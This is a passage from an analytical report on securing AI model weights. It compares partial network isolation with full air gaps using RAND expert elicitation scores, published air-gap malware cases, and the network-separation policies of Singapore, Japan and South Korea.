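AI probably weakens partial isolation more than a full air gap, but this is an inference from how the costs break down, and no published experiment has compared the two. In the example above, defeating either one from scratch costs $3.5 million, of which reusable exploits make up $3 million for partial isolation and $900,000 for the air gap. If AI makes those exploits ten times cheaper, the total falls to $800,000 for partial isolation and $2.69 million for the air gap. An OC3 attacker with $1 million, who could previously afford neither attack, can now afford the one on the partially isolated system, so that system's protection retained against that attacker drops from 100% to zero.

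The state in the example gains much less from AI because it was already reusing its exploits across 30 operations. Its cost of attacking partial isolation falls from $600,000 to $510,000. If the example is realistic, AI helps less well-funded attackers most, because it lets them cheaply obtain the kind of exploits states already had.

The effect should also differ between forms of partial isolation. A filtered gateway that opens complex documents runs a lot of software that may contain flaws. But no software flaw can give a data diode a return path or raise an output limit fixed in hardware. Buyers who expect finding flaws to keep getting cheaper therefore have a reason to prefer controls enforced in hardware.

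Other considerations could reduce the air gap's advantage. The owner of a small gateway can use the same models to search all of it for flaws and fix them before an attacker arrives. Air-gapped systems often receive updates late, so a newly discovered flaw may remain usable inside them for longer. Malicious software that crosses on a drive has to work without instructions from outside, which has made such attacks expensive to prepare, but capable AI agents could reduce that expense. AI might even make employees cheaper to deceive, in which case the $2.6 million that the example treats as fixed would also fall.

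## What have experts estimated, and how were they asked?

Nobody has published how often a state successfully bribes an employee who works with model weights, or how often its malware crosses an air gap, so an analyst who needs such a figure has to ask people with relevant experience. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning their judgements into estimates. The results depend heavily on who answers and on how precisely the questions define success.

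### How RAND produced its scores

The most detailed public elicitation on the theft of model weights is RAND's study from 2024, which drew on interviews with 32 people. (The study's conclusion says 31.)

| Type of expert | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at those companies | 6 |
| National security officials who specialise in information security | 6 |
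| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who once worked at frontier AI companies | 4 |
| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

More than half of the experts worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. They know how such companies operate, but only the six officials are likely to have seen what a top-priority state operation can do.

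The interviews were informal. Interviewers asked which attacks and defences mattered most, and who else they should talk to. Finding experts through other experts is quick, but it can produce a panel of people who think alike. None of the published questions mentions air gaps or compares them with partial isolation.

RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors from the interviews and the literature. These are distinct methods that help an attacker reach or remove the weights. RAND included a method if there was evidence of a real case, if it had the support of most experts who commented on it, or if several experts said that secret cases exist. The experts then judged how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, giving 190 scores.

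In later rounds, the experts saw tentative scores and could correct them, and some met at workshops to debate them in person. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, because RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average.

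This procedure catches obvious mistakes well, but readers can't tell how firm any one score is. An expert who doesn't comment on a tentative score may agree with it or may know nothing about the subject. People also tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. If each of the 32 experts commented on a quarter of the methods, the average method got comments from only eight people. RAND doesn't publish how many answers are behind each score or how much they varied.

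RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker when documented cases proved otherwise. This adjustment is sensible, but it can only raise scores, since no documented case can prove an attack impossible. It may still be too small, because states keep most of their attacks secret.

### What the scores suggest about air gaps

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that are relevant to isolation.

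| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

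On these figures, an air gap is a much larger obstacle to an OC4 operation than to an OC5 one. Both have a better than 80% chance of making progress with a zero-day against an ordinary company. Against an air-gapped network, OC4 has a 20–40% chance of gaining digital access and OC5, the top class, has a 60–80% chance, which makes OC5 between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to gain access.

Bribery scores 4, so it is also a more promising route for an OC4 attacker who faces an air gap. This fits the earlier argument that strong attackers turn to routes that network design doesn't affect.

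OC3 and OC4 get the same score for the air gap, although an OC4 operation has ten times the staff and budget. One possible reason is that the bands are wide, so 21% and 39% both count as a 2. Another is that OC3 includes insiders, who may already have physical access to the isolated computer.

The air gap the experts scored was also leaky. RAND defines this attack as getting into a system that has no network cable but exchanges a lot of data by other means, such as USB sticks. SL5's isolated network should be harder to cross because removals are strictly reviewed, so the 60–80% for OC5 is not an estimate for SL5.

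There is one expert figure for how often real air gaps fail by accident. Many secret American networks run software that constantly checks whether anything inside can reach the internet, and an expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks. It is unclear from the published sentence how many networks that covers. Each air gap would open almost every day if the figure covers one network, but only about once every three years if it covers a thousand. Frequent accidental openings would raise the chance of theft behind an air gap, and so make partial isolation look better by comparison.

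### Why the scores can't be subtracted or multiplied

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. An attacker who needs three such steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success given the ones before, completes all three only 34% of the time. The OC4 scores of about 0.9 for zero-days and 0.3 for air gaps are therefore not probabilities of theft, and the 0.6 difference between them is not the amount of risk that an air gap removes.

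The two scores also assume different targets. For most methods, the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences. For methods meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts were asked to assume that the company has that defence too. The air-gap scores therefore describe an air gap added to an otherwise ordinary company, with basic staff training and no special programme against insiders. Few organisations with an air gap would have such basic defences otherwise.

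Multiplying the scores has a different problem, because it would count some obstacles twice. Each score already allows for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks needed first, such as infecting the outside computer that prepares the USB sticks, and whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. So if an attacker needs a zero-day and must also cross the gap, the chance of doing both can't be calculated as 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

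The scores don't combine well as alternatives either, because they don't show how often two attacks would succeed in the same cases. Suppose, generously, that success did mean a complete theft, and that an OC4 attacker could try both a digital crossing (20–40%) and a bribe (60–80%). The chance that at least one succeeds could be as low as 60% if the crossing only works where the bribe would have worked too, or as high as 100% if the two never succeed in the same cases.

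It is unclear which attacker the numbers describe. RAND says in its explanation of the method that each score represents the most capable actor in the class for that attack, but says in the note under the table that it represents a single arbitrary actor. Under the first definition, the OC3 score for bribery might describe a criminal gang and the OC3 score for physical access a disgruntled engineer, and no real attacker would have both scores.

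None of the 38 methods involves a partially isolated network. There are scores for zero-days in ordinary software and for crossing an air gap, but none for getting through a filtered gateway or past an output limit. The scores therefore give no value for p_partial, the chance of theft under partial isolation, so they can't be used to calculate protection retained.

### From scores to security levels

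RAND used the scores to decide which security level each defence belongs in. Defences against an attack start at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that attack. For example, reading leaked signals scores 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4, where equipment that holds weights may not share a room with untrusted devices. SL5 adds stronger defences, such as deliberate noise and time delays on external connections.

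A cut-off at 1 is fairly tolerant, since that score covers any chance of success up to 20%. An attack with an 18% chance counts as infeasible, yet five independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also considered how measures interact and the need for backup layers, and revised the levels through repeated consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically.

The step from partial isolation to an air gap came out of that consultation. At SL4, the weights sit in a physically separate setup with a few defined and managed connections. Those connections run through simple, specialised hardware that can't execute arbitrary code. At SL5, an organisation can keep the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of hardware security module within an SL4-style setup. Existing modules use encryption keys on request but never release them.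 A version for AI would use the weights to answer questions but be physically unable to output them.

RAND suggests that the second option would be far more robust than the other approaches in the study, including an air gap. It would leave fewer points to attack, and no person or group could access the weights except through a few fixed operations. If RAND is right, this form of partial isolation could retain more than 100% of an air gap's protection. But RAND knew of no existing device of this kind, and many design questions were open, including how to copy weights between devices. The module also would not stop someone from misusing the permitted operations. RAND expected training and some research to stay on the isolated network, while the modules served customers.

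RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also considered SL5 as a whole out of reach in 2024.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their answers were similar for ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, but varied widely for physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual ways into networks. The air-gap scores belong to this second group, so individual answers probably varied widely around the 2 for OC4 and the 4 for OC5.

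At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed about more than individual measures. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging such opposed views can mislead, as an invented example with two experts shows.

| | Ordinary connection | Partial isolation | Air gap | Protection retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
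| Expert A: modest defences suffice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Expert B: little helps | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 94% |

Calculating the protection retained from the averages gives 94%, while averaging the two experts' own percentages gives 75%. The first figure is higher because A expects a much larger reduction in risk, so A's estimates have more effect on the ratio. More importantly, the averaged chances of theft, 0.475 and 0.45, are far from what either expert believes. If A is right, there is no reason to pay for an air gap. If B is right, a company that can't tolerate a theft shouldn't rely on either design.

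The experts also agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. This makes it harder to estimate the value of an air gap from their views, because an expert can endorse all of SL5 while believing that most of its benefit comes from the guards and staff vetting. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

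The two recommendations with overwhelming support were solid, modern security infrastructure and confidential computing, not isolation. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data protected from the rest of the machine while using it. If built properly, this could help partial isolation in particular, because a hacker who got through the gateway and took over the server still couldn't read the weights. In 2024 the technology was immature for AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks.

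### The 2026 studies

For RAND's July 2026 follow-up on training methods and other know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assembled 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Workshop participants received definitions and rating sheets two weeks beforehand so they could form their own views before hearing anyone else's, which was an improvement on asking people to correct a draft.

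The rating scale was cruder, however. Experts answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. (According to another passage in the study, the experts themselves rated feasibility from 1 to 5.) If the conversion used the share of yes answers, the score measured agreement rather than likelihood, and the same number could mean something different in the 2024 study. For example, if all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30% chance of success and considered that feasible, the attack would get the top score, whereas a 30% chance earns a 2 on the 2024 scale.

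Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Like the 2024 study, theirs has an entry for digital access to air-gapped networks but none for partially isolated ones.

The experts' answers depended on whether they were asked about protecting weights or know-how. In 2024, every method based on human intelligence scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. In the newer study, experts rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible to exploit at every level, even for amateurs, because an employee can give away a training method in casual conversation. The recommended isolation is also stricter for know-how. SL4 for weights permits managed connections, but the corresponding level for know-how calls for air-gapped production networks. This is consistent with the earlier finding that output limits protect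 large files but not small secrets.

The panel's make-up may matter as much as the questions. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from commercial cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against states. If commercial experts would score an attack at 2 and intelligence experts at 4, a panel of 15 commercial and 5 intelligence experts would average 2.5, and a panel with the reverse proportions would average 3.5. The intelligence experts may know about attacks they can't discuss, or long experience of secrecy may have made them too cautious, and we can't tell which from the study.

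Part of the dispute was over whether the benefit of strong measures justified their cost, rather than over probabilities. Experts on both sides generally accepted that there was a security need and that the measures were very costly. An elicitation that asks whether a measure is "adequate" or "necessary" mixes the question of whether it is worth the cost with the chance of theft.

The SL5 standard from March 2026 also rests on expert consultation, but it contains no scores. Thiergart and colleagues worked with a technical group of about 100 people and a separate group of security executives over several months of workshops. Where opinions conflicted or information was missing, they listed an open question. One that directly concerns partial isolation is whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The standard's air-gapped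 network may join offices and data centres over such links, using at least two devices from different suppliers. If a state can defeat all the devices on a link, the network has a connection to the outside that its owners don't know about.

These documents aren't independent. At least three security executives whom RAND thanked in 2024 also appear in the SL5 standard's acknowledgments, and the 2024 and 2026 studies share two authors. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate panels would be.

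### How secure are the laboratories now?

An estimate of what an air gap would add has to start from the AI companies' present security levels, and public estimates of those are mostly informed guesses. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most leading laboratories at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart presented this as a personal estimate, since the companies don't publish the information.

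*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on AI Lab Watch, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It also reports Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 and treats it as credible. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It says Anthropic has adopted some measures toward SL4, including limits on outgoing data, but enforces those limits in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

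Together, the estimates suggest some progress between 2025 and 2026, but different people made them without a common test. A single level can also obscure a company's stronger protections. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company with an SL4-style output limit but no proper programme against insiders wouldn't qualify even for SL3.

If the companies are now near SL3, the 2024 scores exaggerate some of the risks they face, because those scores assume an SL1 target. In other respects, the scores are probably too low. They describe what was feasible in 2024, and AI has since made software flaws much easier to find. RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five methods specific to AI systems. Finding individual zero-days wasn't among them, but that method's scores of 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals now look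 especially doubtful.

Expert opinion about the strongest attackers has changed less. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 study, says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. That leaves open whether an existing air-gapped site could protect a model that hardly anyone could use.

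### Testing the experts

None of these studies checked whether the experts were good at estimating probabilities. The best-known way to check is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Besides the main questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

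The method then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated percentages. In a simplified version of the test with ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's low-to-high range. Such an expert would have two or more misses 26% of the time by chance, so two misses are weak evidence of overconfidence. Five or more would happen only about once in 600 times, so an expert with five misses is almost certainly overconfident. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could avoid every miss by always answering "between 0 and 100%", which would be useless.

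An expert's weight in the combined estimate is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. Suppose three experts put p_partial at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for a plain average of 0.5. If their test results give them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. Everyone can see that the third opinion was left out because of that expert's poor calibration, not because it disagreed with the others.

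The Swedish researchers Teodor Sommestad and Hannes Holm brought this approach to computer security. They and their colleagues asked specialists how likely particular attacks were to succeed with and without certain defences, and weighted the answers using Cooke's method. Comparing partial isolation with an air gap also requires changing the defences while keeping the attack the same. However, they asked about much more ordinary attacks than an OC5 operation.

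Good test questions for scoring experts must resemble the real ones, and such questions are hard to find for attacks by states. An expert who predicts well how fast companies install updates may know nothing about recruiting spies. Red-team exercises could supply better questions if the experts made their predictions before learning the results. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies run such exercises against important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. The results would probably be secret, but an agency could still use them to score experts with security clearances and publish the panel's weighted estimates without describing the attacks.

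### A better question about partial isolation

In a new elicitation, researchers could directly ask experts to compare the protection from partial isolation with that from a full air gap. One possible version is below, with an output limit like RAND's example for SL4.

| What the question fixes | What the experts are told |
|---|---|
| Asset | A model with 1 TB of weights, of which any 100 GB would be worth stealing |
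| Attacker | One OC4 operation: 100 people, $10 million and one year, free to use any method |
| Open design | An ordinary filtered internet connection |
| Partially isolated design | One gateway for text requests and answers, with a hardware cap of 50 GB per year |
| Air-gapped design | No connection; people may take out up to 50 GB per year on approved drives |
| Everything else | The same guards, staff vetting and monitoring in all three designs |
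| Success | At least 100 GB of weights outside the company's control within the year, whether or not anyone notices |

Each expert would privately give a low, a middle and a high value for each of the three chances of theft. With the figures assumed here, an attacker who stayed within the cap could remove only half of the necessary data through the gateway in a year, so the experts would have to judge how likely the attacker is to defeat the cap or find another way out. Supporters and critics of output limits should be able to say where they differ on that question.

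People often find small probabilities hard to judge, so a second question could approach the ratio from another side. Imagine 100 operations that succeeded against the open design. How many would have failed against the gateway, and how many against the air gap, if the attackers could switch to the best route still available? Call the two shares g and a. If isolation only ever prevents thefts and never makes new ones possible, then

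p_partial = p_open × (1 − g) and p_airgap = p_open × (1 − a)

Substituting these into the formula for protection retained cancels p_open and leaves g / a. An expert who answers 60 and 80 thinks partial isolation retains 75% of the air gap's protection, and doesn't need to know the overall chance of theft to estimate this.

The interviewer can check the two sets of answers against each other. If the same expert had earlier given 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three designs, protection retained would be 0.3 / 0.4, also 75%. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask the expert why. If an expert thinks isolation can also help attackers, for instance by delaying updates, the interviewer would also have to ask how many of the operations that failed against the open design would have succeeded against each of the others.

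The organisers should repeat the questions for an OC5 operation, where opinions differ most, and for a small secret such as an encryption key, where the cap is useless. They should also publish each expert's answers anonymously, along with the expert's background. Readers could then see whether intelligence and commercial specialists disagree about the gateway, bribery or both, which they can't tell from the published scores.

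## What do breaches and national network-separation rules show?

Some evidence about isolation doesn't depend on experts' judgement. Researchers have found malware that crossed air gaps, and inspectors have found supposedly isolated networks that were connected to the outside. Singapore, Japan and South Korea separated government networks from the internet on a large scale, and all three later relaxed their rules.

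### Malware that crossed air gaps

The security company ESET (2021) compared all publicly known malware built to work across an air gap. It counted 17 "frameworks", or sets of malicious programs that pass information between an isolated computer and an attacker. All 17 were designed for spying, ran on Windows and crossed the gap on USB drives, though some were made 15 years apart. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using the hidden radio, sound or light signals that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories.

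Attackers ran most of the frameworks from a distance. They infected a computer that had an internet connection, then relied on employees to carry drives between it and the isolated one. In rarer cases, they seem to have had an accomplice on site. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. The others could also bring commands in, but most of these accepted only a few simple ones, such as copying certain files. An air gap therefore seems to make an attacker's software much harder to control, even once it is inside.

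As with a slow line, small secrets are more exposed than model weights. If a spy could hide 1 GB on an employee's drive per trip, stealing 100 GB of weights would take 100 trips.

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that steals confidential data, especially from important machines that may be offline. According to Cybersecurity Help's *GoldenJackal APT targets air-gapped systems in latest cyber espionage campaign*, the group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and later used a new, more modular toolset against a European government organisation. The group thus built two toolsets for attacking air-gapped systems within a few years.

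### Why the count isn't a failure rate

Calculating how often air gaps fail requires knowing how many air-gapped networks attackers tried to enter and how many they entered. The 17 frameworks provide neither number. Attackers may have used one framework to enter dozens of networks, while ESET knew of three others only from leaked documents and had no samples of them.

If each framework entered ten networks, there were 170 break-ins over 15 years. The yearly risk per network would then be about 1.1% if there were 1,000 networks worth attacking, or about 0.011% if there were 100,000. Both estimates fit ESET's findings. The true number of break-ins could be higher, because isolated computers don't send security companies the data they normally use to discover malware.

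The count also can't show whether such attacks are becoming more common. Four of the 17 frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020. Several frameworks had operated for many years before anyone exposed them, so a burst of discoveries may reflect a change in who was looking.

The findings are more informative about the routes attackers use. If all 17 known frameworks used USB drives, an organisation with an air gap should probably control its drives before it worries about radio signals from its cables. ESET calls removing or disabling USB ports the ultimate protection, but accepts that not every organisation can do without them. The same advice applies to a partially isolated network if its staff carry drives in and out.

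### Networks that only seem isolated

An expert told RAND of about 300 unintended communications a year, but this figure is hard to interpret because the number of networks is unclear. We would also need to know how long each connection lasted, how fast it was and whether an attacker could have used it. For example, a test message that escapes through a badly configured router is much less serious than an open connection to a server that holds secrets.

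Still, even a short opening could matter to an attacker who already has software inside. An uncapped connection at 10 gigabits per second could carry 100 GB in 80 seconds, while the same transfer would take two years under RAND's example limit for SL4. A supposedly air-gapped network that occasionally opens by accident could therefore lose more data than a properly capped one. RAND adds that attackers may cause such openings deliberately, for example by disrupting an important service so that staff hurriedly connect outside equipment to repair it.

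Industrial networks have the same problem. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, writes that most networks people assume are air-gapped turn out not to be when inspected. Engineers set up mobile hotspots for remote access, suppliers get temporary connections for repairs, and employees plug in their phones to charge. The alliance doesn't say how many inspections were done or how many connections they found.

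Sean McGurk, who then worked on industrial security at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in 2011 that hundreds of assessments of private companies had not found a single operations network separated from the company's office network. On average, there were 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250. These figures cover all the companies assessed, but they are fifteen years old, the companies weren't a random sample, and some may not have believed that they had an air gap.

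An estimate for a planned air gap should therefore include some chance that it has an unnoticed connection. Suppose the chance of theft is 0.2 behind a working air gap and 0.8 behind one with such a connection. If 10% of air gaps have one, the average chance of theft is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. With p_open at 0.8 and p_partial at 0.5, protection retained rises from 50% to 56%, because the air gap provides less protection on average. The gateway may also have unnoticed connections around it, which would raise p_partial too.

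### Singapore separates its officials from the internet

Singapore's government announced in June 2016 that it would cut its employees' work computers off from the internet. Fortune (2016) reported that the rule would cover about 100,000 computers by May 2017. Officials could still browse on a second device that had no access to the work e-mail system or citizens' data, according to GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*. The separation was meant to stop anyone from extracting those data over a web connection.

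The policy, called internet surfing separation, removed web browsing from work computers but left e-mail on them, so it was a strict form of partial isolation rather than an air gap.

The drawbacks were mostly lost time and convenience. *Secure Internet Surfing*, from the government's technology agency, GovTech, describes the separation as a last resort, chosen because no mature alternative was on the market, and acknowledges that it reduced productivity. An official interviewed in Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet* had to share two internet terminals with about 20 people in the department. Neither source gives the hours lost. Microsoft lists other drawbacks of separating government networks, such as duplicate servers that sit idle except at peak times, but gives no cost figures.

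### The SingHealth breach

The rule didn't cover public hospitals. Between August 2017 and July 2018, attackers broke into the network of SingHealth, Singapore's largest healthcare provider, and stole the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients. They also took the medication records of about 159,000 of these patients, including the Prime Minister, who was their main target. *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces the summary of the report by a government-appointed Committee of Inquiry, which gives this timeline.

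| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 23 August 2017 | Attackers get into the network, most likely through a deceptive message |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | They spread to more computers and take over accounts |
| 11 June 2018 | Administrators first notice unauthorised logins and failed attempts to reach the patient database |
| 26 June | Attackers obtain a login for the database |
| 27 June to 4 July | They copy patient records and send them out |
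| 4 July | An administrator notices strange queries, and staff stop them |
| 10 July | The national cyber security agency learns of the attack |
| 20 July | The government announces the breach |

The attackers took ten months to get in and reach the database, then eight days to remove the records. The first warning came 16 days before the theft began. By Schwartau's condition, the defence failed because detection and reaction took too long, and much of the delay was in reaction. The manager responsible for reporting security incidents put off doing so because it would put the team under pressure.

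An output limit would have helped less here than it does with model weights. If each patient's details took up 200 bytes, the details of 1.5 million patients would total 300 MB. RAND's slowest line, at 400 KB per hour, would have taken a month to send them all, but it would still have sent about a quarter in eight days. The Prime Minister's record would probably have taken less than a minute to send.

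### Would separation have stopped it?

Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean thought the hospitals should have had the same separation as the rest of the government. The Online Citizen's *SingHealth fiasco* (2018) quotes him as saying that the connected front-end computers gave intruders "an attack surface of many thousands of users".

Separation would have removed the web connections that attackers use to control their software and extract data. It might not have stopped the first infection if that came by e-mail. The attackers would then have needed another route out of the network, and a group willing to spend ten months on the operation might have found one.

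The Committee's findings don't depend on network separation. It concluded that the theft wasn't inevitable because SingHealth's technology provider could have fixed many of the weaknesses that the attackers used. Some servers had an unnecessary connection to the patient database, administrators could log in without a second proof of identity, and some of their passwords were weak. A test in early 2017 had found several such problems. *Prevention Is No Cure*, Ee's case study of the breach, reports that staff had marked some of them as resolved when they weren't.

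The Committee recommended that the health sector weigh the benefits and drawbacks of full internet separation and isolated browsing, and add controls for the risks that remained. In isolated browsing, a separate server opens web pages and sends the user only a picture of them. The Committee did not choose between the two, and the public summary includes no estimate of how much riskier isolated browsing would be than full separation.

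Ee suggests keeping only the most sensitive patients' records on paper. This would give a few small, valuable secrets something close to an air gap without disconnecting the hospital.

### What separation cost the hospitals

The government imposed internet separation on SingHealth on 19 or 20 July 2018 (official accounts differ). The other two groups of public hospitals had followed by 23 July, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018).

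In *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018), published by Singapore's Ministry of Health, the health minister lists immediate problems with laboratory reports, referrals to private doctors, insurance claims and video assessment of suspected stroke patients. When a member of parliament asked whether the measures affected waiting times, the minister answered that waits might be longer but gave no figure. The minister also said that Hong Kong's Hospital Authority and the American provider Kaiser Permanente had not adopted full separation.

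The *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2019) adds emergency care, prescribing, research and teaching to the list. Some hospitals had no stroke specialists and relied on video calls to the National Neuroscience Institute, so the separation rule meant engineers had to install a dedicated line for them. Such a line is probably much safer than open internet access, but someone comparing isolation designs should count these exceptions as part of the design.

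The ministry then planned three levels of access. Staff who didn't need the internet would have none. Most others would use a second device. Those who urgently needed the internet and patient records on the same screen, such as emergency doctors looking up an obscure toxin, might get isolated browsing. The ministry said isolated browsing would greatly reduce the attack surface but not eliminate the risk. It planned a six-month pilot in one hospital group, starting in early 2019.

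Singapore's civil service moved in the same direction. The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020) reported that most of the country's 146,000 public servants would be able to browse the web on their work laptops from 2 November 2020. The new system opens web content in isolated containers and filters out malware. In the terms used here, Singapore replaced a strict form of partial isolation with a filtered gateway. The change shows that the government considered the gateway good enough for ordinary office work, but it doesn't show how much protection was lost.

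### Japan's three layers

Japan separated its municipal networks after a leak in which the isolated system was never breached. In 2015, attackers stole about 1.25 million records from the Japan Pension Service after employees opened malicious e-mails. The main pension system had no internet connection, but employees had copied records from it to file servers on an office network that was connected to the internet. An air gap doesn't protect copies kept outside it, so a company that keeps its weights on an isolated network is also exposed if researchers copy them elsewhere for convenience.

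The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications then had municipalities divide their networks into three parts, mostly by 2017. The first holds systems that use residents' national identity numbers, such as those for tax and welfare. The second is for internal administration and connects to a closed network between local governments. The third is for web browsing and outside e-mail. Files from the internet must be sanitized before they enter the administrative part. Prefectures also began routing their municipalities' internet traffic through shared, monitored gateways.

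The ministry reviewed the system in 2020 and credited the three layers with a large fall in security incidents, but it relaxed them because they were inconvenient for employees and made cloud services and remote work difficult. Municipalities could keep the original layout, or they could move most office computers to the internet-facing part if they added closer monitoring and outside audits. Under a further option, they could move some important administrative systems there too. In 2024 the ministry allowed municipalities with the original layout to connect directly to certain cloud services.

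The reported fall in incidents is plausible, since separation should block a lot of ordinary malware that arrives by e-mail. But the shared gateways came in at about the same time, so we can't attribute the fall to separation alone. The fall also doesn't show how a municipality would fare against an intelligence service, which would account for very few of the incidents before or after the change.

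### South Korea's accidental connection

South Korea began separating government work computers from the internet in the late 2000s. It extended the policy to finance after an attack in March 2013 disabled computers at banks and broadcasters. Financial companies had to separate their data centres physically by the end of 2014, and the requirement for their offices followed.

The South Korean military's internal network was also supposed to be separate from the internet. In 2016, attackers got into it through a military data centre server connected to both networks. South Korea identified the attackers as North Korean. A member of parliament said the following year that they had taken 235 GB of data, including war plans, and that the defence ministry hadn't yet identified most of it.

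This is the most relevant of the three cases to model weights, because the attackers were working for a state, the network was supposedly isolated, and the amount stolen was more than twice the 100 GB used in earlier examples as a useful part of a 1 TB model. The cause was a connection that shouldn't have existed, so the case provides little evidence about a working air gap. It does suggest that regularly checking for such connections can be as important as deciding to have an air gap. A hardware output limit on every outgoing line might also have reduced the loss, but only if someone had known about this line.

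South Korea has since moved towards graded rules. In August 2024, its Financial Services Commission announced a plan to relax network separation in finance gradually, beginning with supervised exceptions for generative AI and wider use of cloud software. The National Intelligence Service has developed a framework for government that applies different controls to classified, sensitive and open information. The main arguments for both changes were that uniform separation lowered productivity and kept organisations from using new technology. Those are good reasons to reconsider the rules, but they aren't evidence that the risk of theft has fallen.

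### What can a before-and-after comparison show?

The 2018 attack on Singapore's hospitals is a less clear test of network separation than it first seems. The technology provider and the cyber security agency began containing the attack on 10 July, but malicious activity reappeared on 19 July. The hospitals then separated their computers from the internet, and nobody detected suspicious activity after 20 July.

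But 20 July was also the day the government told the public about the breach. The attackers then knew for certain that the authorities were looking for them, which may have been reason enough to stop. They had also already taken the Prime Minister's records. The lack of further detections is weak evidence too, because the same attackers had gone unrecognised in the network for months.

Other defences changed as well. The hospitals reinstalled servers, blocked connections to the attackers' computers, made users change their passwords and sped up the installation of better detection software. *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says the cyber security agency told every critical sector to remove unnecessary outside connections and install one-way devices such as data diodes. The civil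 service also changed more than one defence. The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee lists the separation policy under 2016 and the blocking of unauthorised USB devices under 2017, so any improvement in the following years could be due to either.

Reporting rules also changed when Singapore's Cybersecurity Act came into force on 31 August 2018, obliging the owners of critical systems to report incidents within set times. This can distort a comparison of incident counts before and after separation. Suppose a sector has 100 incidents a year and reports half of them. If separation cuts the incidents to 60 and the new law raises reporting to 90%, the official count rises from 50 to 54 even though the real number has fallen by 40%.

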